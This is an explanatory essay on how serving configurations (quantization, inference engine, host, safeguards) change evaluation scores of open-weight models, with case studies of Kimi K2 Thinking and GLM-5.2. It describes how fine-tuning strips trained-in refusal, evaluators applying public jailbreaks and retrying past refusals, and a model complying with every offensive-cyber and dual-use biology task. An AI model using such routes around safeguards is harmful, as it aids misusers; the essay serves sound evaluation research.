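# Which serving configuration should evaluations of open-weight models test?

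## Serving configurations and the three candidates for testing

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's R1. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) put the leading open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones on prominent benchmarks.

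Developers, governments and independent researchers evaluate open-weight models, often before release. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as solve mathematics problems or write software. Dangerous-capability evaluations measure whether it can give serious help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Safety evaluations measure how it behaves, particularly which harmful requests it refuses.

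Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can choose how to run it, whereas the developer of a closed model largely makes that choice for everyone. Some users may therefore run an open-weight model in a configuration that no evaluator has tested. An evaluator with a limited budget has to decide which configuration to test, and scores can differ greatly between configurations.

### What the downloader decides

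A serving configuration is the set of choices needed to get answers from a model's weights. It includes the inference engine (the software that does the computing), the numerical precision of the loaded weights, and the prompt template, which holds the user's words and marks where each turn of the conversation begins. It also includes settings for how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, how much text the model can take in, and how long an answer may run.

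Some of these settings seem minor, but they can affect a score more than the ability an evaluator wants to measure. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran one model, Qwen3-8B, on a standard set of 1,319 school mathematics problems and changed only the maximum length of an answer. With a limit of eight tokens (word fragments), the model scored 0.08%. With a limit of 1,024, it scored 93.18%. Nobody would publish the lower figure, since the limit had cut off every answer. The result at 256 tokens is more worrying, because the score of 51.55% could pass for the true result of a mediocre model, although 59.2% of the answers had hit the limit.

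The choice of inference engine also affects results. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, counted 200 engines and tested five of them against a reference implementation, using the same 16-bit weights, prompts and hardware. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 scored 78.5% on a set of mathematics problems under the reference software and 61.9% on the same problems under Ollama, a popular program for running models at home. Its vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusal) varied by 8.9 percentage points across engines. These are the extreme cases, and for three of the five models, mathematics scores varied by less than half a point. Pape and colleagues attribute the differences to engine defaults, which a careful user can correct, and to small numerical drift from speed optimizations.

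The downloader also decides which safeguards stay on. Model-level safeguards are refusal behaviors that the developer has trained into the weights. System-level safeguards operate outside the model and include input and output filters, monitoring, and the ability to close accounts. Whoever hosts the model controls the system-level safeguards, and for a downloaded model that is the downloader. Developers can publish filters alongside their weights, but anyone who holds the model can trivially switch them off, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Trained-in refusal comes with the weights, but further training can remove it and compression can alter it.

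### How quantization works

Most home users have to lower a model's precision to fit it in memory. Compressed copies are usually made from 16-bit weights, though some developers release the model at 4 bits, as with Kimi K2 Thinking. At 16 bits per parameter, a 30-billion-parameter model's weights alone take up 480 billion bits, or 60 gigabytes, which is more than an ordinary graphics card holds.

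Quantization shrinks the file by rounding every weight to one of a small set of values. A simple version works on small groups of weights, often 32, 64 or 128 at a time. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, write the rule as

Q(w) = Δ · Round(w / Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

where N is the number of bits and Δ is the step between neighbouring values. Suppose that the largest weight in a group, ignoring sign, is −0.4, and that N is 4. The step is then 0.4 / 8 = 0.05. Four bits can encode sixteen whole numbers, from −8 to 7, so the group can hold only the sixteen values from −0.40 to 0.35 in steps of 0.05. Now take a weight of 0.137. Divided by the step it gives 2.74, which rounds to 3, and the file keeps the 3. When the model runs, the engine multiplies the 3 by the step and computes with 0.15. The error is 0.013, and nothing in the file allows anyone to recover the original number.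 This is an ordinary error, not an unlucky one: Lin and colleagues put the average at a quarter of a step, which here is 0.0125.

Each group also has to store its own step, so "4-bit" files are always somewhat larger than the name suggests. With b bits per weight and s bits of scaling information shared by a group of B weights, the actual size is b + s/B bits per weight, a formula that *MXCode* (2026) gives for one family of formats. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, lists 4.50 bits per weight for builds with groups of 64 and 5.00 for builds with groups of 32, which is 32 bits of overhead per group in both cases. At 4.5 bits the 30-billion-parameter model needs about 17 gigabytes instead of 60, so a single 24-gigabyte consumer card can run it with some room left for the conversation. At 8.5 bits, a typical figure for 8-bit files,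 it would need about 32 gigabytes.

Several formats and methods will recur:

- FP8 stores each number in eight bits as a small floating-point value, and *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) recommends the variant with four exponent bits and three fraction bits for weights.
- MXFP4 builds on the shared-scale blocks of *Microscaling Data Formats for Deep Learning* (2023): 32 four-bit numbers share one eight-bit scale, always a power of two, at a cost of 4.25 bits per weight.
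- GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp and Ollama, a single file that holds the weights and everything else an engine needs to load them, at any of a long list of precisions.
- AWQ runs sample text through the model to find the small share of weights that matter most to its output, and scales them up before rounding so that they lose less.
- GPTQ, which Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) introduced, also uses sample text, but rounds the weights of each layer in turn and adjusts those still unrounded to make up for the error so far.

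AWQ and GPTQ are methods for deciding how to round, FP8 and MXFP4 are number formats that define the available values, and GGUF is a container file format. A GGUF file can mix precisions within one model, as the common 4-bit recipe Q4_K_M does. The documentation for llama.cpp's *quantize* tool lists Q4_K_M at 4.89 bits per weight for an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and Kaya reports 5.00 for smaller models.

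The label "4-bit" therefore does not identify a build. MXFP4 allows only the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, positive or negative, times the block's scale (*CertiSum*, 2026). With a scale of 1/16, which suits a block whose largest weight is about 0.4, the nearest available value to the earlier weight of 0.137 is 0.125. So one 4-bit format turns the weight into 0.15 and another into 0.125, with errors of nearly the same size and opposite sign. Whether such differences together affect a model's behaviour is an empirical question.

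Making a build takes one command, and anyone can upload the result. The GGUF specification by ggml, the project behind the format, includes a field for the name of whoever quantized the file, but only recommends filling it in. Users can also train the compressed copy further, using software described in Hugging Face's *GGUF* documentation that expands the file back into 32-bit numbers, though this does not restore the lost precision.

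### Three scores for one model

Let S(c) be the score of a model on some test under serving configuration c, for instance the percentage of harmful requests that it refuses. Write d for the developer's configuration and u(c) for the share of all use that happens under c, so that the shares add up to 1. Finally, let A(B) be the set of configurations that an adversary with budget B can build, where the budget covers money, hardware, data and skill. Modified weights count as members of A(B). An evaluator could then try to report any of these:

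- the developer's score: S(d)
- the usage-weighted average: Σ u(c) · S(c), summed over all configurations
- the adversary's worst case: the minimum of S(c) over all c in A(B)

The worst case is the lowest score when testing refusal and the highest score when testing a dangerous capability.

An invented example shows how far apart the numbers can lie. Suppose that three builds of one model are in circulation, with these results on a set of harmful requests and a set of hacking tasks:

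| Build (all figures invented) | Share of use | Refuses harmful requests | Solves hacking tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's 16-bit version | 10% | 98% | 40% |
| Common 4-bit build | 70% | 95% | 38% |
| Heavily compressed build | 20% | 80% | 30% |

The developer's refusal score is 98%. The usage-weighted average is 0.10 × 98 + 0.70 × 95 + 0.20 × 80, or 92.3%. The worst of the three builds refuses 80% of harmful requests. If modified weights count and someone fine-tunes a copy until it refuses only 5%, the worst case falls to 5%. If that copy accounts for 1% of all use, the average falls only from 92.3% to 91.4%.

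The ranking reverses on the hacking tasks, where the developer's own 16-bit build scores highest, at 40%, because compression reduces skill in this example. Finding the worst-case configuration takes both columns of the table, since a misuser needs a model that both complies and succeeds. If refusal and skill were independent, the 16-bit build would successfully help with about 0.8% of harmful hacking requests, the common build with 1.9% and the heavily compressed build with 6%. The fine-tuned copy would successfully help with 38%, assuming it kept all its skill.

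Each of the three formulas has a term that is hard to determine. The developer may use more than one configuration, for example reporting benchmark results at 16 bits but serving customers at 8. The shares u(c) depend on whether one counts downloads, people or prompts, and no central log exists for any of them, though there is indirect evidence, discussed later. For the worst case, nobody can list everything in A(B), let alone test it all. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), standard tests that only feed a model inputs and read its outputs give a lower bound on the worst-case harm. The true harm may therefore be greater than anything evaluators have measured.

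### What an evaluator might be claiming

The relevant score depends on the claim it has to support. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network for third-party evaluators, accordingly discusses an evaluation's objectives near the start, along with the choice of tests. For open-weight models, three kinds of claim are easy to confuse.

To claim that a model cannot do X is to put an upper limit on its capability in every configuration within an adversary's reach, so a single success in any of them refutes the claim. A failure is much weaker evidence, because a model that fails under one prompt may succeed with a better prompt, with tools, or after some training. Evaluators use the term elicitation for the work of finding out whether it can. Even a hundred failures under a careless setup are weak evidence for the limit, as is a failure on a build that compression has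 made less capable.

A guarantee about behaviour, such as "the model refuses X", has to state which configurations it covers. Otherwise it is false of practically any open-weight model, because enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Someone can check a more specific claim, such as "These five builds, with unmodified weights and this template, refuse at least 95% of these requests." Evidence about capability can't establish such a claim, because a build may keep nearly all of its skill at mathematics and still answer requests that the original refused, or it may refuse more often.

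"Users meet X this often" is a claim about an average, so a rare failure doesn't necessarily refute it, as it would a claim that X never exceeds some limit. But supporting the claim requires knowing how much each configuration is used. Testing a single configuration supports it only if that configuration accounts for most real use or the others behave similarly.

Readers could take a headline such as "the model refuses 98% of harmful requests" in any of these senses, even though the figure was measured at the developer's precision. In the invented example, the figure holds for a tenth of actual use.

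### The case for each candidate

If everyone tests the developer's configuration, a second laboratory can repeat the measurement, and a reader can compare two models knowing that the difference comes from the models. This matters most when the gaps are small. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Pape and colleagues found that Qwen3 4B beat the small DeepSeek R1 by 35.9% to 33.3% under the reference software and lost by 35.4% to 35.9% under another engine, though such reversals were rare in their data. Papers often report too little for readers to identify the cause afterwards. In the same survey, as Verma relates, only about 36% of the papers that ran models locally and released no code named their engine. The US standards agency NIST put out draft guidance on benchmark evaluations for comment in 2026, and *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its announcement,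 describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as only beginning to emerge. While practices are this unsettled, evaluations should use a fixed configuration. The developer's version is also the one the developer can answer for, and other people's copies derive from it.

If the purpose is to protect the people who use a model, however, the test should match how they run it. Kaya observes that chat models on laptops and phones are usually 4-bit copies of the model that was evaluated, and that people take it on trust that a copy still refuses what the original refused. Most people who run a copy don't want to attack it, and Bengio and colleagues note that many users lack the skill or the incentive to strip out safeguards. Their protection is therefore whatever refusal survives in an ordinary build. An average compliance rate across the builds in use also converts directly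 into a number of incidents. In the invented example, ten million harmful requests would get 200,000 compliant answers if everyone ran the developer's version, and 770,000 at the actual mix of builds. A regulator or a school deciding whether to allow the model would want the figure for the actual mix.

The argument for testing the worst case starts from the fact that a release cannot be undone. The host of a closed model can patch it for everyone or withdraw it. Platforms can take down an open-weight model, which stops many casual misusers, but Bengio and colleagues point out that motivated people can still find copies elsewhere and that a developer cannot make anyone install a fix. Once people have downloaded the model, they can copy, modify and rehost it without the developer knowing. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that this makes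 every step before release more important. For the gravest harms, such as a biological attack, one capable misuser is enough, and that person will choose the most useful version available, not the most popular one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore recommends that developers consider everything a downstream actor could do to the safeguards in the weights, including fine-tuning, pruning, quantization and merging with other models, and warns that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across that range. Developers can at least attempt such a test before release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers trained their own gpt-oss model for dangerous tasks, and the results contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

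## Kimi K2 Thinking, a model released at 4 bits

On November 6, 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model with most of its weights at 4 bits. The developer's configuration, d in the formulas above, is therefore low-precision. The published files do not include a 16-bit original.

The model has about a trillion parameters and uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which layers contain many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Moonshot AI stores the weights of these mixture-of-experts components as 4-bit integers (INT4), according to *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*. The scheme is weight-only, so activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it runs, keep a higher precision. Artificial Analysis (2025) gives the model's size as about 594 gigabytes, or roughly 4.75 bits per weight, compared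 with just over a terabyte for Moonshot AI's earlier Kimi K2 Instruct, which was released in FP8. A pure 4-bit file would take 500 gigabytes, and the scaling factors and the parts left at higher precision account for the rest.

### Training with the rounding switched on

Moonshot AI used quantization-aware training during post-training, so the model learned while its weights were being rounded, rather than being compressed from a finished 16-bit model.

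In the usual form of this method, the training software keeps a high-precision copy of each weight w but runs the model with the rounded value Q(w). The loss L, which measures how badly the model did on a training example, then includes whatever harm the rounding caused. The difficulty is in deciding which way to move w. A rounding function is a staircase, flat almost everywhere, so its slope gives no direction. The standard trick is to ignore the staircase when computing the slope, and to update the stored copy as if no rounding had happened:

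w ← w − η · ∂L/∂Q(w)

where η sets the size of the update. Take the weight of 0.137 from the earlier example, where the available values lay 0.05 apart. The model runs with 0.15. If 0.10 would serve it better, repeated updates push the stored copy down until it passes 0.125, and from then on the model runs with 0.10. If 0.15 stays, the other weights adjust to it. At the end the developer publishes the rounded values.

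Compressing a finished model provides no such feedback. GPTQ corrects for rounding error as it works through a layer, but it doesn't retrain the model on its intended tasks.

Moonshot AI says it made this choice because "thinking" models write very long answers, and ordinary quantization often causes them substantial performance losses. The announcement gives no score for a 16-bit version, so the benefit of the special training is unknown. Moonshot AI says it obtained all the benchmark results at INT4, so someone who downloads the files and runs them unchanged is using the same weights, at the same precision, that Moonshot AI tested.

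The rest of the serving configuration can still differ. Moonshot AI ran its benchmarks with a context of 256,000 tokens and let the model think for up to 96,000 tokens on competition mathematics. The chat mode on its website had fewer tools and allowed fewer rounds of tool use, and the company warned that chats there might not reproduce the published scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, the model scored 51.3% with search tools, but 44.9% when Moonshot AI blocked access to Hugging Face, where test material might have leaked.

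### What compressing a finished model costs

Most open-weight models do have a 16-bit version, and several groups have measured how much capability they lose when someone compresses it. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, tested reasoning models on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and programming. At 8 bits, the best method lost less than one point on average at every model size, even with weights, activations and the KV cache (the stored results for text already processed) all rounded. Lower precision gave these results for three versions of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of R1:

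| Model size | Average score at 16 bits | Change with 4-bit weights (AWQ) | Change with 3-bit weights (AWQ) | Change with MXFP4 weights, activations and cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 63.30 | −1.13 | −6.76 | −60.40 |
| 14 billion | 71.88 | −1.94 | −5.31 | −14.31 |
| 32 billion | 74.49 | −0.82 | −3.23 | −12.19 |

The losses from 4-bit weights are smaller than Moonshot AI's warning suggests. The very large MXFP4 losses come from rounding everything at once. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on an open model family unrelated to Kimi, separates the effects of rounding weights and activations in a 375-billion-parameter model, using NVFP4, another 4-bit floating-point format. Four-bit weights with 4-bit activations lowered scores by an average of 0.74 points over three benchmarks, and the loss disappeared with 8-bit activations.

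Averages also hide larger losses on the hardest problems. When Liu and colleagues used a better method to round the 32-billion-parameter model's weights, activations and cache to 4 bits, the model lost 4.17 points on problems from a US mathematics competition and nothing on primary-school arithmetic. An evaluator who finds no damage when testing a compressed build on easy questions has therefore learned little about its performance on difficult tasks, which make up most of dangerous-capability evaluations.

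Quantization can also hurt performance on long documents. In *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) tested five Llama and Qwen models on tasks with long inputs and long answers. The average loss was 0.8 points or less with the two 8-bit methods. With the 4-bit methods, it was 1.8 points for AWQ, 2.7 for GPTQ and 6.9 for BNB-nf4. The differences between models were much larger and could not have been predicted from these averages. In a test of finding facts hidden in long texts in 26 languages, Llama-3.1 70B lost 59 points with BNB-nf4, while Qwen-2.5 72B gained 0.6.

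Lower precision can harm agents, models that carry out a task over many steps using software tools, without noticeably changing their final score. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models play a customer-service agent for a telephone company, with another model as the customer. Gemma-4-31B solved 66.7% of the cases at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4 bits, a difference well within the noise. But the share of its tool calls that named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%, with the entire increase occurring between 8 and 4 bits. Nearly all of these calls were for actions only the customer could take, such as switching the phone to airplane mode.

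The score hardly moved because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per case, which usually left the agent room to recover. Many real tasks allow fewer. When Jang and colleagues recalculated the results from the same logs with a limit of two, the gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions grew from 1.3 points to 16.7. This was the worst of ten combinations of model and task, and only one other showed a significant increase in errors. Qwen-3.6-27B almost never called a wrong tool at either 16 or 4 bits.

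Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, saw something similar in coding agents. None of their four models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy at 4 bits, but the smallest changed how it worked. At 16 bits, it solved 17 problems without running its code first and 10 after running it. Under 4-bit AWQ, it solved none without running its code first and 25 after running it.

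Such comparisons can depend heavily on the scoring. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) compared 8-bit and 4-bit copies of a small Llama model on recovery from temporary tool failures. Under one prompt, the 8-bit copy led by 28.3 points. When Hu rescored the same logs without forgiving badly formatted output, the 8-bit copy trailed by 15.0 points.

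Developers can measure these losses and publish them with the model, as *K2-Horizon* does for GGUF builds, the kind that people run at home. The 32-billion-parameter model matched or beat its 16-bit score at every level of compression. At Q4_K_M, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 2.1 points, the 3.7-billion model lost 6.9, and the 0.9-billion model lost 5.3.

If a claim is about the most a model can do, an 8-bit build of a 16-bit release is usually a fair substitute for the original. A 4-bit build is riskier, particularly if the model is small or the task is long. These cautions don't apply to K2 Thinking as released, because its original weights are 4-bit.

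### The same weights on different hosts

Few people can load a 594-gigabyte model at home, so most users presumably reach K2 Thinking through a hosting company. The hosts' listings differ in precision and context length. DeepInfra's *Kimi K2 Thinking* lists FP4 precision and a context of 131,072 tokens, while Featherless' *Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025) lists FP8 and 32,768 tokens.

Neither label proves that the host changed the weights. "FP4" may be a loose name for any 4-bit file. If it is meant literally, the host has altered the model, because INT4 values are evenly spaced and FP4 values are not, so the weights cannot all be converted exactly. Moving from INT4 to FP8 can be harmless if the host keeps the original scaling factors, but it adds a second rounding if the host does not. The context limits are a clearer problem, because Moonshot AI's mathematics tests let the model think for up to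 96,000 tokens, which cannot fit in a context of 32,768. Verma's experiment showed how cutting off answers affects a score.

Moonshot AI built the K2 Vendor Verifier to check hosts, mainly on their tool calls, and extended it to the new model in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025). The verifier sends a host the same conversations and tools that Moonshot AI sent to its own service, according to *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the documentation for a version included in the EvalScope testing toolkit. It then compares the two sets of replies, checking whether each reply ended in ordinary text or a tool call and what the call contained.

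Two numbers come out. Schema accuracy is the share of tool calls whose contents follow the required format. The other is an F1 score for agreement on when to call a tool:

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

TP counts the conversations in which both services called a tool, FP those in which only the host did, and FN those in which only Moonshot AI's service did. Suppose each service called a tool in 100 conversations, and 73 of these were the same. F1 is then 146/200, or 0.73, which is about EvalScope's pass mark. The mark has to be well below 1 because the model's output is partly random, so even two runs on the same service would not agree perfectly.

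Moonshot AI reported that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across hosts. It gave a fuller account in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, released with a broader checking tool and a later model, Kimi K2.6. The company traced many of the odd benchmark scores that users had reported since K2 Thinking to wrong sampling settings, and its own service now enforces the correct settings in thinking mode. But it also found a "stark contrast" between its service and a third party's on one benchmark, and after testing more hosts it called the difference widespread. The post does not give the size of the difference or how much of it came from precision.

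The broader tool adds tests of image input, programming and competition mathematics. Moonshot AI chose the mathematics test because its long answers reveal cache faults and quantization damage that short tests miss. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. An outside evaluator could test one host this way, but perhaps not every host after every software update.

Moonshot AI sells access to its own service, so it has an interest in showing that other hosts are worse. The verifier also treats that service as correct by definition, so even a better host would count as deviating. However, there is some evidence from outside the company. For vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer ran the verifier on the earlier Kimi K2. Moonshot AI's service had made 1,286 tool calls with no format errors, but the first attempt with vLLM, one of the most widely used inference engines,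 gave very different results. The engineer treated this as a software fault and began debugging it. That explanation is consistent with the differences between engines that Pape and colleagues measured.

### What CAISI found

CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within NIST, evaluated K2 Thinking in November 2025 and published the results in December. CAISI judged it the most capable model from a Chinese developer at the time of its release, though behind the leading US models. K2 Thinking scored 40.0% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, level with DeepSeek V3.1 and below OpenAI's GPT-5 at 73.5%. Its answers to politically sensitive questions matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

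The summary does not state the precision, build or host, and it refers readers to CAISI's earlier evaluation of DeepSeek models for its methods. For a 16-bit release, that omission would leave readers unsure which of several builds was tested. It matters less here because anyone who ran the published files unchanged ran INT4. But if CAISI used an outside host, readers cannot tell from the summary which of the differences described above might have affected the scores.

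Evaluations also need to state the rest of the configuration, as a discrepancy between two scores for K2 Thinking illustrates. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Moonshot AI reported 71.3% and CAISI measured 56.2%. This 15-point gap is far larger than the usual loss from 4-bit weights in the studies above, and Moonshot AI measured its own figure at INT4. The software around the model is a more likely cause. Moonshot AI used an in-house agent program with a system prompt rewritten for the tests, and had reason to tune it for its own model, whereas CAISI was comparing models from several developers. CAISI's figures are therefore the better guide to how K2 Thinking ranks against GPT-5, though Moonshot AI's figure is better evidence of what the model can do with good elicitation.

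CAISI also found little uptake of Kimi K2 Thinking. A month after release, it had less than 5% as many Hugging Face downloads as OpenAI's gpt-oss, also released at 4 bits, had at the same point.

### Newer Kimi and DeepSeek releases

Moonshot AI used 4-bit weights again for Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from July 2026. The *Kimi K3* model card lists MXFP4 weights and MXFP8 activations, with quantization-aware training from the supervised fine-tuning stage onward. In November 2026 the company released the weights of K3.1 Pro, which builds on K3 and has the same number of parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). That report does not mention the new model's precision.

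DeepSeek's current model was released at a higher precision. The Hugging Face page for V4.1-Flash-1017, from October 2026, has the tags "8-bit precision" and "fp8", although such tags can cover a mixture of formats. Precision also varies outside the weights. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical paper on the model family, includes a 4-bit format for the main KV cache. An evaluation that says it tested "the 4-bit version" of this DeepSeek model therefore probably tested a compressed version of what the developer released, while the same phrase for Kimi K3 would refer to the release itself.

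Evaluators who use a developer's own service instead of downloading the weights also risk testing the wrong model, because the developer can change which model a name refers to. DeepSeek (2026) announced that from September 14, 2026, all requests for V4-Pro would go to V4.1-Flash until a successor was ready. Anyone who repeated a V4-Pro test through the service after that date would have measured a different model.

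After a model's release, other people can still make versions that differ from the one its developer tested, as they have with Kimi K3. *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*, a third-party conversion to a different mix of formats, scored 92.9% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 93.5% for the original, a difference of about one question. *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit* goes much further and stores most of the model at about 2.5 bits per weight. Moonshot AI trained the weights for MXFP4, and its published scores don't measure how they perform at 2.5 bits.

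## Three evaluations of GLM-5.2

The Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. Moonshot AI had published Kimi K2 Thinking only at 4 bits, but GLM-5.2 exists in 16-bit and 8-bit versions, so evaluators had to choose between them. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on July 8 and released it on July 17. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also published results in July, and the nonprofit SaferAI tested the model as well.

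All three evaluations found GLM-5.2 some months behind the leading closed models. Their results on refusals seem to conflict. CAISI found that the model refused most of the malicious requests in one of its tests, whereas SaferAI reported no refusals.

### What each evaluator ran

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives by far the fullest account of its serving configuration. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It sent no requests to Z.ai's service or any other host's, and it warns that tests run through those services might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

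CAISI used the FP8 version instead of the 16-bit one because FP8 "seems to be the version that Z.ai itself serves for users". Its evidence is a listing on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosts. The hedge is justified because the listings for Kimi K2 Thinking showed that such labels are weak evidence. In this case, "the developer's configuration" therefore means the version the developer sells rather than the most precise one it has published. The 16-bit weights would have been the stricter choice for a claim about the most the model can do, though the usual 8-bit losses are too small for the difference to matter much.

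For the remaining settings, CAISI followed Z.ai's recommendations on context length, answer length, sampling, the system prompt and the handling of earlier reasoning, and it set thinking to the maximum. For mathematics, it also added a Z.ai prompt asking for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. CAISI measured scores 5–10% lower without it. That difference is larger than 8-bit rounding usually causes, so an evaluator who recorded the precision but not the prompt would have omitted the more important setting.

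CAISI ran GLM-5.2 without filters and left its trained-in refusals in place, but its setup for the closed US models depended on the test. For capability, it ran versions of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview with system-level safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. For safeguards, it ran US models as the public gets them, with filters. The safeguards comparison is fair as a measure of what a person would encounter when running GLM-5.2 privately or using a US model through its developer. It is much weaker evidence about whether Z.ai trained its model to refuse less than OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to, because the filters may account for part of the difference.

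AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the hacking ability of open-weight and closed models. Its only information about hosting is in a footnote on prices, where AISI says that real costs may vary because it did not use first-party providers for the open-weight models. This rules out Z.ai's own service, but AISI may have run the weights itself or paid another company to do so. AISI does not state the precision. It did no special elicitation or optimization for these models, and says that its setup therefore probably underestimates their maximum capability slightly.

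The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* relays SaferAI's findings from a TechCrunch report. According to that account, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, and it refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks (those involving knowledge with both legitimate and harmful applications). The article does not give the numerical precision, the host, the prompts or the number of tasks.

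| | CAISI | AISI | SaferAI, as reported by The Next Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Downloaded from Hugging Face, unmodified | Not stated | Not stated |
| Precision | FP8 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Host | CAISI's own cloud servers | Not stated, except that it was not Z.ai | Not stated |
| Safeguards in place | Trained-in refusal only | Not stated | Not stated |
| Elicitation | Developer's settings, maximum thinking, Z.ai's mathematics prompt | Nothing specific to the model; five attempts per narrow task | Not stated |
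| Capability result | Cyber skill similar to Claude Opus 4.6 | Similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks and Opus 4.5 on long attacks | A few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Refusal result | Refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, and none of 10 exploit-development tasks | Safeguards largely did not impede testing | Refused no offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks |

### Why the capability results agree

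Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, four months before GLM-5.2. CAISI judged the two models similar in cyber skill. AISI also found them similar at all four difficulty levels of its narrow tasks, which are 70 problems in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, also placed GLM-5.2 in a similar range to Opus 4.6, though with lower reliability. Irregular hosted GLM-5.2 itself and does not state the precision either.

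Such agreement is reassuring, but "similar to Opus 4.6" is a coarse measurement, and differences between configurations would have to be large to change it. CAISI's method shows how large. It assigns each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the results of many models on many tasks, on the assumption that the chance of success is

p = σ(θ − δ), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

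On CAISI's scale, a model whose capability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of success. If compression lowered a model's success rate on middling tasks from 50% to 48%, the odds would fall from 1 to 0.92, or 14 points on this scale. CAISI's May 2026 rating of DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 95% margin of error of 28 points either way, so a loss of two percentage points on every task could go unnoticed. Such a loss would also hardly matter to a claim about which older model GLM-5.2 resembles.

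Long attacks are a harder case. AISI's simulated corporate network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines, and attacking it requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 on average kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with the older Opus 4.5. AISI notes that these results cannot show whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it cannot sustain a long plan. A poor serving configuration could also cause a stall, because an attack with many steps has more chances to fail from tool-call errors like those Jang and colleagues saw at 4 bits.

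Irregular's results make a faulty host a less likely explanation. Irregular ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, where the model solved three hard self-contained tasks but none of the challenges in a suite of multi-stage attacks. In those challenges, it often completed the reconnaissance or an early exploit but then failed to carry on. Irregular concluded that the model was weak at sustained execution rather than technique. Two separate installations are unlikely to have faults that produce the same pattern. An effect of reduced precision is harder to rule out, because both evaluators may have used the same FP8 files. Testing the 16-bit version on one of these long attacks would help show whether precision matters, but none of the evaluators reports having done so.

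Estimates of the overall gap also depend on the tasks. AISI put the gap at four to seven months. Barry later estimated six to seven months using GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI.

Refusals can distort any of these capability scores, since a model that declines a task gets the same zero as one that can't do it. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark, according to The Next Web. SaferAI's comparison of Opus 4.7 and GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks therefore can't be based on a complete run of that benchmark on both models. CAISI avoided this problem by testing US models without their system-level safeguards, which most outside evaluators don't have the access to do. AISI got occasional refusals from DeepSeek V4 Pro, mostly in reverse engineering, and got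 past them by retrying a few times.

### Why CAISI saw refusals and SaferAI saw none

CAISI measured refusal of cyber requests in two ways. One test consisted of 30 single requests for help with tasks such as sabotage, writing exploits and evading defences. CAISI gave each request a clearly stated malicious or unauthorized purpose, because many hacking tasks also have legitimate uses. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests. CAISI then tried 30 publicly available jailbreaks and selected the one that worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 still fully complied with only a small share of the requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

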